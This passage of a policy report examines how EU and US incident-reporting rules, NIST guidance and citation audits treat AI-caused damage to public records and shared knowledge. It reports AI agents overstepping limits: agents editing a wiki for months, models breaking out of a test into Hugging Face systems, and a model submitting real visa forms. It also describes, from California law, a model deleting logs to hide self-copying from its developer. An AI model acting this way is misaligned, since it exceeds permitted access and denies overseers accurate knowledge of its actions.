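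Somebody must also have breached an obligation. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It doesn't generally create duties for private companies, so a regulator would have to find another law that the company had broken. If it found one, the error in four countries might also be a widespread infringement, in which case the provider would have two days to report it instead of 15.

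### Incidents involving the most capable models

Article 55 sets a separate duty that isn't limited to high-risk systems. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025, for Reuters) reports that companies providing these models have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce their risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement to report "without undue delay". It also notes that the Commission has published a form for these reports and doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

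Article 55 applies whether the model is used to score exams or to format footnotes. It could therefore cover both the chatbot that gave the wrong polling day and the tool that invented the citations, if they ran on a sufficiently capable model. But the company still has to report only serious incidents, and the same four kinds of harm are the starting point for deciding what counts as serious. The fabricated citations would not qualify, for the same reasons as before.

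The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, although it has limited legal force. Under Measure 9.2 of its safety and security chapter, an incident report should cover the resulting harm and the "victim or affected group", as well as items such as the dates, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and a root cause analysis.

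A company can enter "readers of the medical literature" as the "affected group" without naming anyone. The report is also meant to include patterns from the company's own monitoring that are probably connected with the incident, such as aggregate data on near misses. This is one of the few places in any reporting scheme where a company could record that an incident was one of thousands, but only once there is a serious incident to report. The Code doesn't call for a baseline or the number of false items.

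Companies that sign the Code also agree to look for incidents in outside sources, including press reports, research papers and incident databases. In principle, an entry in AIID could therefore prompt a report to the AI Office.

The Code also goes beyond the Act's list in Article 3(49) by setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model. Its drafters could have added serious damage to public records in the same way, but they didn't.

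Two incidents in 2026 showed the limits of this scheme. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left more than 15,000 edits on a German programming wiki in May and June, and that nobody noticed until late August. OpenAI had signed the Code, but *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the Code's deadlines don't cover this kind of event. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that similar ones in future may not be. If a break-in at a named company is a borderline case, invented references with no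 clear victim are presumably well outside the duty to report.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The Act's rules on assessing risks in advance are broader. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build products on the model.

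The phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to cover epistemic harm. Recital 110, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, gives examples of systemic risk that include negative effects on democratic processes, the spread of false content, and disinformation that threatens democratic values. Recitals help people interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

The condition about capabilities is harder to satisfy. Weak models also invent references, often more than strong models do. A company could therefore argue that invented references result from a lack of capability, so the risk isn't specific to its most capable model. The opposite argument is that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot and people check its work less. If 99 out of 100 references are right, a consultant may stop checking before reaching the false one, so total harm could rise even as the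 error rate falls. Both arguments are plausible, and the Code leaves the initial judgement to the company.

Under the Code, companies identify risks in two ways. First, each company lists the risks that its model might pose, based on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples of these types include risks to freedom of expression and information, risks to democratic processes, and risks from false content. The Code also lists model features that can create risk, including a tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure the sources of information, which fits the Deloitte case well. The company then decides which risks on its list are systemic.

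Second, there are four risks that a company must always treat as systemic:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over AI;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Only harmful manipulation concerns knowledge. The Code defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. This would cover a campaign that used a model to deceive millions of voters. It would not cover the chatbot that gives the wrong polling day by accident, the invented citations or the corrupted registry, because none of these is strategic.

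An early draft of the Code, from November 2024, included persuasion, manipulation and large-scale misinformation in its list of systemic risks. Its examples included a loss of trust in the media and AI's tendency to make knowledge more uniform or too simple, both epistemic harms that can occur without anybody intending them. The final Code's list of risks that companies must always assess contains neither example, though a company may still identify these harms for itself under "society as a whole".

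The shorter list can be defended because some risks are hard to measure. A company has to decide in advance how much of each systemic risk it would accept, and for the four compulsory risks it has to define measurable levels, including at least one that its model has not reached. A company can test experimentally how well a model persuades people, but it is much less clear what the levels would be for a loss of trust in the media, or how anyone would trace a change in trust to one model. If companies had to assess every vague risk, they might write a few paragraphs about each and learn little.

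The harms that are easiest to test in a laboratory aren't necessarily the most damaging. Invented references can be measured too, since a company could ask its model for 10,000 references and check how many exist. This wouldn't measure how many end up in published documents, but persuasion experiments don't measure how many voters a campaign will deceive either. Being hard to measure is therefore a good reason to leave out general distrust, but a weaker reason to leave out fabrication.

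Even when a company assesses an epistemic risk, the public may not learn its conclusions. Companies send their full reports to the AI Office, and the Code asks them to publish a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, imposes its own duty to assess systemic risks, and it is the stronger of the two laws for false voting information. The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires their operators to assess, at least once a year, any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, elections and fundamental rights, including media freedom and pluralism. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit.

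A risk can count under the DSA even if it isn't specific to highly capable models and nobody meant to mislead anyone. For example, a search engine that accidentally tells people the wrong polling day has a foreseeable negative effect on an election. The law's explanatory text also suggests judging severity partly by how many people a risk could affect and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. Judging how hard restoration would be in effect requires a baseline, which the AI Act's incident definition lacks.

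Until recently it was uncertain whether the DSA's strictest rules could apply to a chatbot. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold for those rules. But ChatGPT writes an answer rather than just returning links like a traditional search engine, so it was unclear whether it counted as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it does, because the law should look at what a service does for its users.

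The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and the risks it must assess include risks to elections.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The search feature had 159.1 million users in the EU by the time of the designation. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people don't experience ChatGPT as a search engine, because they ask a question and it may or may not search the web before answering. The Commission calls this a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is a "related system", which OpenAI would have to assess along with search.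 If they are wrong, a false polling date might be covered when ChatGPT found it on a website but not when the model produced it without searching.

Vermeulen and Lemoine also expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT chooses, ranks and cites its sources, and how this affects publishers. If people read the chatbot's answer instead of visiting the newspaper that reported the story, the newspaper loses income, and eventually there may be fewer newspapers to cite. That would be an epistemic harm even if every answer were accurate. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, take readers away from news sites.

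AlgorithmWatch can do this because the DSA gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest services, and ChatGPT's designation extends this right to OpenAI's data. Researchers can use the data to check a company's own account of its risks, which is much harder under the AI Act's Code. For example, they could request the data needed to estimate how often ChatGPT gave European users false information about an election. Operators of these services must also publish their risk assessments and audit reports, although they can remove confidential material.

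The Omnibus now links the AI Act and the DSA. When an AI system is part of one of the largest platforms or search engines, the DSA's risk assessment is the "first point of entry" for judging the system, according to the European Union. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

This may also supply the obligation that was missing in the voting case. From January 2027, OpenAI will have a legal duty to reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections and fundamental rights. If it neglected that duty and many people missed a vote as a result, one could argue that it had breached an obligation "intended to protect fundamental rights" and that the error was therefore a serious incident under the AI Act. No regulator seems to have tested this argument, and not every wrong answer would be a breach, because the DSA requires only reasonable steps.

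The DSA doesn't produce incident records, however. Operators assess each year how their service might affect civic discourse, but they don't have to file a report each time it misinforms someone. The DSA also doesn't cover the other two cases. A civil registry is not an online platform, and a consultant's AI tool may have far fewer than 45 million users, even if a report written with it is published on a government website.

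## What do US frameworks and incident laws cover?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. It has voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, and a few binding state laws on companies that build the most capable models. NIST has described epistemic harm more directly than the EU's list of serious incidents does, but the White House has told the agency to remove some of the relevant language. The state laws mainly cover mass casualties and very large property losses.

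### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose a state court wants a language model to write short public summaries of its judgments. To govern the risk, the court decides who is responsible for the summaries and how much error is acceptable. To map it, staff work out who will read the summaries and what could go wrong, such as a lawyer relying on one that misstates the ruling. To measure it, clerks compare a sample of summaries with the judgments. To manage it, the court fixes any problems found, restricts the tool or stops using it. NIST wants organisations to keep doing all four for as long as they use the system.

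NIST doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, so two courts could find the same error rate, make opposite decisions, and both be following the framework. This is a weakness when the harm is epistemic, because the court chooses how much error to accept while lawyers and the public suffer most of the consequences.

The framework is more helpful on baselines. NIST notes that when an AI system replaces human work, managing the risk requires some measure of how people did the job, although this is "difficult to systematize". For the court, the baseline would be how often the clerks' own summaries misstated a ruling. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't show that the risk is low or high. A court that has never checked its summaries therefore can't cite the lack of known errors as evidence that they are accurate.

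NIST's diagram of possible harms has three headings, and Hyperproof's *Navigating the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from a compliance software company, gives the wording:

- Harm to people covers individuals, groups and society. The examples of societal harm are "harm to democratic participation or educational access".
- Harm to an organisation covers its operations, its reputation, and losses of money or security.
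- Harm to an ecosystem covers "interconnected and interdependent elements and resources", the global financial system, supply chains and other interrelated systems, and the natural environment.

So "ecosystem" here mostly means nature and the economy, not the information environment. NIST probably didn't have case law in mind, although it fits the wording. Judges build on earlier judgments, so one could argue that case law is also a system of interdependent parts and that false summaries damage it.

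The court's false summaries fit more naturally under societal harm. They needn't stop anyone from voting or going to school, because the diagram only gives examples and a risk manager can add others. NIST also notes that the people harmed "are not always direct users of a system", which applies to someone who reads a false summary without using the model. Putting society under "people" also avoids the problem with Smuha's account, in which society seemed to be a victim separate from its members.

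### Information integrity

In July 2024 NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion guide on generative AI that is usually called the generative AI profile. Two of the twelve risks it lists are directly about false information.

The first is "confabulation", when a system confidently presents false content. NIST counts invented citations as confabulation, and these can make people trust an answer more than they should. It also says the wider effects are hard to estimate because people use the systems in so many ways.

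The second is "information integrity", which NIST defines as the whole range of information in a society and the ways people create, share and use it. That definition is too vague to establish what counts as damage. NIST's description of high-integrity information is much more useful. Such information is accurate, and it is clear which parts are fact rather than opinion or inference, what is uncertain, and how much vetting the information has had. Readers can also verify it, trace it to its original sources and see who has handled it.

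Several of these can be checked. The first version of Deloitte's report clearly failed on sources, because some of them didn't exist. It also gave readers no warning that an AI tool had completed the citations. Two people could probably agree on both points without agreeing on whether Deloitte's conclusions were right. (The AI Incident Database's label of the same name is narrower.)

Under this heading, NIST says that generative AI can make it easier to spread falsehoods by accident, especially those that come from confabulation. It can also help people deceive others deliberately, by producing realistic fake images or messages aimed at particular groups. Both kinds of falsehood may "erode public trust in true or valid evidence and information". Most incident schemas have no place to record this last harm, in which people disbelieve a true report.

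NIST's example of lost trust is less convincing. A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online and share prices briefly fell, which shows that people believed the fake. It would have shown lost trust if people had later ignored a picture of a real explosion because they remembered the fake.

In a footnote, NIST offers one possible way to group the twelve risks. It classes confabulation as a technical risk and information integrity as a risk of misuse by people. Its examples of "ecosystem / societal risks" are data privacy, environmental damage and intellectual property. NIST acknowledges that some risks belong in more than one group. Taken literally, though, the grouping would put a research literature full of fakes under technical risks if the fakes were accidental and under misuse if they were deliberate. Neither case would count as harm to society, although the literature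 might be equally unreliable in both.

The profile also lists many suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. One is to reconsider how much risk the organisation will accept, taking account of "public information integrity risks, including impacts on democratic processes". This calls for a judgement and needn't produce a number.

Another NIST action is to decide the minimum contents of an incident report, such as a title, the date, the system, a description, the impacts and the people affected. An organisation could easily record an epistemic harm in these fields, listing "readers of the court's website" as the people affected. But NIST tags the action only with information security, so a team working through the information integrity risks might miss it.

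A third action does produce numbers, such as the number of incidents detected and the response times. NIST suggests using these to measure how well an organisation and its suppliers manage content provenance, the record of where content came from and who has changed it. These measures are useful, but they don't cover accuracy. If the court's supplier correctly labelled and logged every AI-written summary, it could do very well on provenance even if half the summaries were wrong.

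NIST suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds for confabulation before they approve a system. The court could refuse to use any model that misstates more than one ruling in 500. That would limit the share of new summaries that are false, but it wouldn't show how many lawyers had relied on the false ones. If the court published ten times as many summaries, it could also meet the threshold and still publish more false ones than before.

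### The order to remove "misinformation"

On 23 July 2025 the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, which grew out of an order President Trump had signed in January, according to Andrews in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. In the plan, the White House told NIST to revise its risk framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

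NIST doesn't appear to have published the revision. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among its future work. By August, a notice above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) said a revision was in progress. The agency's main AI page, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), updated on 30 September 2026, still links to the framework.

The administration's case is about free speech and neutrality. In its AI Action Plan, it demands that developers build AI systems "from the ground up" with freedom of speech in mind, and it objects to "ideological bias", as quoted in PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* explains that an executive order on the same day directed federal agencies to buy only truthful, ideologically neutral models.

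People often disagree about what counts as misinformation, and a company that wants to follow NIST's guidance may suppress claims that officials dislike, even if the guidance is voluntary. The profile gives some support to this worry. Its description of the information integrity risk includes content that "may not distinguish fact from opinion", which would cover many newspaper columns and political speeches. An administration could reasonably want a federal standards agency to stay out of such disputes.

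Critics argue that the administration is doing some of what it objects to. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* predicted opposition from digital rights groups, which have long argued that the federal government shouldn't police speech online. It also noted that the purchasing order gave little detail on how to judge whether a model was neutral. To refuse a contract because a model's answers are biased, an official has to decide which answers are biased.

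Two other objections are about whether the plan would work. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* calls the goal of unbiased AI that pursues objective truth "laudable", but its discussion of lending points out that AI depends on existing data collected over decades. Removing a word from a framework does not correct errors or bias in those data. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) argues that the US had little red tape to remove compared with the EU. This is true of the NIST framework, which is voluntary, though voluntary guidance can still influence companies.

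A buyer who wants "truthful" models needs a way to identify false answers, so the administration hasn't avoided the problem of deciding what is true. It could reasonably argue that deciding this for its own purchases, which it has to do somehow, is different from advising every company in the country about what is false.

The revision's effect on epistemic harm depends on what NIST removes along with the word "misinformation". The framework's executive summary and its chapter on types of risk don't use the word. The 2024 profile does, but it is a separate document, and the instruction names only the framework. Even if NIST edited the profile too, it could keep confabulation, which covers invented books and court rulings without using the disputed term. The sentence on trust in valid evidence is more likely to change, because it attributes the loss of trust to "disinformation and misinformation".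 NIST could replace those words with "fabricated content" and keep the point, or delete the whole sentence.

The same plan supports some work against epistemic harm. It recommended that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. NIST planned to release tools and data in September 2026 to help examiners test suspected deepfakes to a standard suitable for court. Whether a recording is genuine is usually a narrower question than whether a political claim is misleading, so people may agree more about protecting evidence than the argument over "misinformation" suggests.

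### What "super intelligence" means in federal documents

Since the autumn of 2026, federal documents have used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter reported in November that an executive order of 29 September had told agencies to use the term but had not changed the legal definition of AI. The term doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, uses it for systems that help with credit decisions and customer service (OCC, 2026).

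The name change complicates research on incidents. A search for "AI incident" will find NIST's May 2026 workshop but may miss its November report on that workshop. Someone counting federal documents by keyword could easily mistake the new name for a loss of interest in AI.

### NIST's work on incidents

The AI Action Plan also called for NIST to help include AI in the standards and practices that organisations use to respond to incidents. NIST held a workshop on this on 14 May 2026. The opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposed two categories.

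The working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident covers anything that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of systems it enables or creates, or of the information stored on them. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. According to the slides, these harms "may be scoped, e.g., to national security and public safety", and the plan for future work focuses particularly on those two.

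This approach treats the same damage differently depending on who caused it. If an attacker breaks into the court's AI system and changes 500 stored summaries, that is an incident as soon as the summaries are at risk, whether or not anybody reads them. If the model writes 500 false summaries by itself, it has malfunctioned, and Raunak and Cihon list hallucinations as an example. But for this to count as an incident, somebody would have to show that the summaries caused harm, and perhaps that the harm affected national security or public safety. A false account of a contract dispute would presumably affect neither.

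The difference has a practical reason. Security teams already have procedures for attacks, and an unauthorised change to a file is relatively easy to define. If every false sentence from a chatbot counted as an incident, NIST would receive an enormous number of reports. It could exclude most chatbot errors by counting only false material that had entered a record people rely on.

Other speakers had broader lists. Slides by the MIT AI Risk Repository's team (MIT AIRI) included false information and "loss of consensus reality" among AI risks. McGregor, presenting the AI Incident Database, sorted incidents into accidents, security and misuse. The presentation also listed common data fields as a possible task for NIST. Common fields would be very useful for recording epistemic harm, which has no agreed unit of measurement.

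NIST published Internal Report 8621 on the workshop in November 2026. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", which is broad enough to include an AI tool accidentally putting false entries in a public record. The announcement doesn't single out epistemic harm, and the future work it describes is mostly about writing security guidelines, helping model developers, collecting evidence, sharing information and assigning responsibilities.

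A separate federal reporting process is on the way. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The tests, in May and August, produced a total of 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

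This was a near miss for a public record, because an AI system had submitted applications from invented people through an official channel. Twenty such applications are easy to discard, but if thousands of agents did the same, officials would have to spend time separating real applicants from invented ones, and the department's application statistics might become unreliable.

In response to the visa applications, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting "breaches, hacks, and other incidents". Given what prompted the demand, "other incidents" may well include similar cases. The process Michael designs will determine whether it also includes a chatbot's invented citations.

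### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws apply to developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
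- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

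Developers would have nothing to report under SB 53 if chatbots filled part of the medical literature with invented references, doctors chose a worse treatment as a result, and 60 patients died over three years. More than 50 people would have died, but not in a single incident, and no model would have done any of the three things on the list.

If an AI agent with no human oversight hacked a land registry and changed the ownership records, and the owners lost $2 billion of property, the incident would probably be reportable because of the property loss. The damage to the registry would be included only as part of that incident. If the agent instead hacked an archive of old court judgments and changed the records, the developer might have no duty to report it, even if historians and lawyers could never repair the archive.

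Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that doesn't require anybody to be hurt. For example, a model might delete the log entries showing that it had copied itself to another computer. The developer relies on those logs to know what the model is doing, so deleting entries is an epistemic harm in a fairly literal sense. The legislature evidently thought that damage to this sort of evidence could be serious before it led to any injury. However, the deception has to show an increased risk of catastrophe, and it has to harm the developer's knowledge of its own model, so misleading the public doesn't qualify.

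The visa applications would probably not be reportable either. They injured nobody, and the model seems to have reached the real website by accident, without trying to deceive Anthropic.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also counted some near misses as incidents, including a model acting on its own without a user's request, if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The visa case fits the first part of that description quite well, but 20 incomplete forms are weak evidence of an increased risk of harm on that scale. Later amendments brought the act's terms close to California's, so it would leave out the same epistemic harms.

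Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is a similar law, according to an article on the RAISE Act by the news site The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If SB 315 also defines an incident by mass casualties or huge property losses, harm to shared knowledge could count only if it caused one of those, or perhaps if it involved deceiving the developer.

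These high thresholds are defensible in laws about catastrophes because they keep the number of reports small and because an emergency office can usually establish how many people have died. But the laws lack even the indirect route in EU law, where an epistemic harm may be reportable because it breaches fundamental rights. A company could comply with SB 53 while its model put false entries into thousands of public records, as long as no single incident was catastrophic.

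## How is damage to public records and bodies of evidence measured?

None of these laws requires anyone to search public records for false entries. Most of the evidence about the damage comes from researchers who checked samples of court decisions, scientific papers or web pages.

Studies of this damage measure three quantities. AI use is the share of documents that people wrote or edited with an AI system. Falsehood is the share that contain something untrue, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Reliance is how often people believe the falsehood or build on it. If a chemist asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of a sound paper, only AI use goes up. If the chatbot also adds a reference to an experiment that never happened, falsehood goes up too, and reliance goes up when somebody else cites the experiment. So high AI use isn't evidence of much falsehood, and a lot of falsehood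 may do little damage if nobody relies on it.

### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. It generally includes a decision only if the court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material an AI made up. Charlotin makes exceptions, at his discretion, for some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but the court didn't confirm it.

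The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023. Two lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the court asked for the decisions, they handed in copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, and the database records the whole case as one entry.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 to 2,334 by 23 November. But the quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

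The fall may be partly due to late discovery, since Charlotin will presumably find more decisions from the recent quarters. If the quarters refer to decision dates, and the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of the 879 cases added since May were decided since May. The rest would be older decisions that he found late.

The database measures only falsehood, and only when a court noticed it. It provides little evidence of reliance, because a judge who spots an invented precedent doesn't follow it. The worst case would be a judge who did follow one, but that would enter the database only if somebody noticed later. The database also doesn't give a contamination share, since nobody has checked all the filings that no judge complained about. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered". That seems fair for the cases courts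 have caught, given that US courts alone receive millions of new cases a year.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate count of UK cases, which reached 100 in October 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so its total is not comparable with Charlotin's.

### Fabricated references in scientific papers

References are useful for measuring falsehood because a cited paper either exists or doesn't, and public indexes list most existing papers. The two largest audits of references appeared in May 2026.

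Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, looked for individual fabricated references in nearly 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research. The papers dated from January 2023 to February 2026 and had 125.6 million references, 97.1 million of which came with an identifier that should lead to the cited work. The team's software checked whether each identifier did and, if not, looked for the work in four databases, as Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) explains. The team counted a reference as an error if the paper was real but the identifier was wrong, and as a fabrication if none of the databases contained the paper.

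The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000. The trend is more worrying than the total, because the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

These figures are probably much too low. Topaz's team left out the 28.5 million references without an identifier, and invented references are presumably less likely than real ones to have an identifier. They also tested how many of the flagged references were fake, but not how many fakes the software missed. They couldn't establish what caused the fabrications. The causes might include careless use of chatbots and fraud by "paper mills", businesses that mass-produce papers for sale.

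For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from PubMed Central and three sites where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). They searched for each title in two large indexes, removed references to things like news articles, cleaned up badly parsed titles, and searched Google Scholar for any titles still unmatched. Some still had no match, but the researchers did not try to identify which individual references were fake.

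Some cited titles went unmatched even before chatbots, because of typing errors and obscure publications. But the unmatched share was roughly stable from 2020 to late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used it as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

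For PubMed Central, the two audits differ by a factor of roughly 20. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025, or about 0.013% of the references they could check, compared with Zhao's 0.27%. The references without identifiers probably explain much of the gap. But Zhao's figure depends on the assumption that the share of unmatched references would have stayed the same without AI. If authors have also started citing more obscure work, some of the extra unmatched references are real. Some evidence supports Zhao's reading, since research areas with more AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44.

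In a smaller study, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), reporters at the journal *Nature* worked with a company called Grounded AI to screen more than 4,000 2025 publications from five large publishers. The reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to something that didn't seem to exist, 22 had been wrongly flagged by the software, and 13 were unclear. If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the year's seven million or so publications have an invalid reference. That rate is seven times the rate in *The Lancet* for the same year, even though the reporters didn't check the few hundred other publications that looked somewhat risky.

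Computer science has had more scrutiny than any other field, perhaps because its researchers can write the software to check references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with a fabricated reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *GhostCite* (2026) covers 2.2 million references from eight AI and security venues and flags 2,530 (about 0.1%) as possible problems. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), on computing education, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as fabricated. At the main computing education conference, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

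Researchers can count fake references in submissions, which measures the burden on editors and reviewers, or in published papers, which measures what gets past them. The company GPTZero screened over 700,000 references in submissions to a 2026 machine learning conference and sent 9,000 for checking by hand. An editor of a political economy journal told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. It would be badly wrong to quote her 25% as the rate for published political science papers.

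Most of the fake references are spread thinly across many papers. In *The Lancet*, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, though one had 18 among its 30 references. Zhao and colleagues found that the growth was mostly in papers where fewer than a tenth of the references were unmatched. Banning a few bad authors would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

### Correcting for detector error

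All of these studies rely on detection software that makes mistakes, and when its target is rare, false positives can easily outnumber correct detections.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of bad items that it flags. Its specificity is the share of good items that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged items are a mixture of bad items it caught and good items it got wrong:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

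Rearranging this gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that a detector flags 8% of the pages in an archive as AI-written, and that it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%. Then

true share = (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.86 ≈ 4.7%

In an archive of 1,000 pages, about 47 would be AI-written. The detector would catch 42 of them and wrongly flag 38 of the others, so nearly half of its 80 flags would be false.

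If the specificity is 92% instead, the top of the fraction becomes zero, and so does the answer, because this detector would flag 8% of an archive that had no AI text. Lowering specificity by four percentage points therefore reduces the answer from 4.7% to zero. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 90% to 80% in the first example would raise the answer only to 5.3%.

In January 2026 the information systems researcher H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any publication. After a reader asked how the figures fitted together, İlter checked them and found that the result did not hold. The corrected version from November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14%, or 13 out of 9,012.

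The original software read the papers as PDFs, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words after them and made valid identifiers look fabricated. It also treated parts of tables as references and extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated. It missed all 13 fabricated citations, 11 of which were in two papers.

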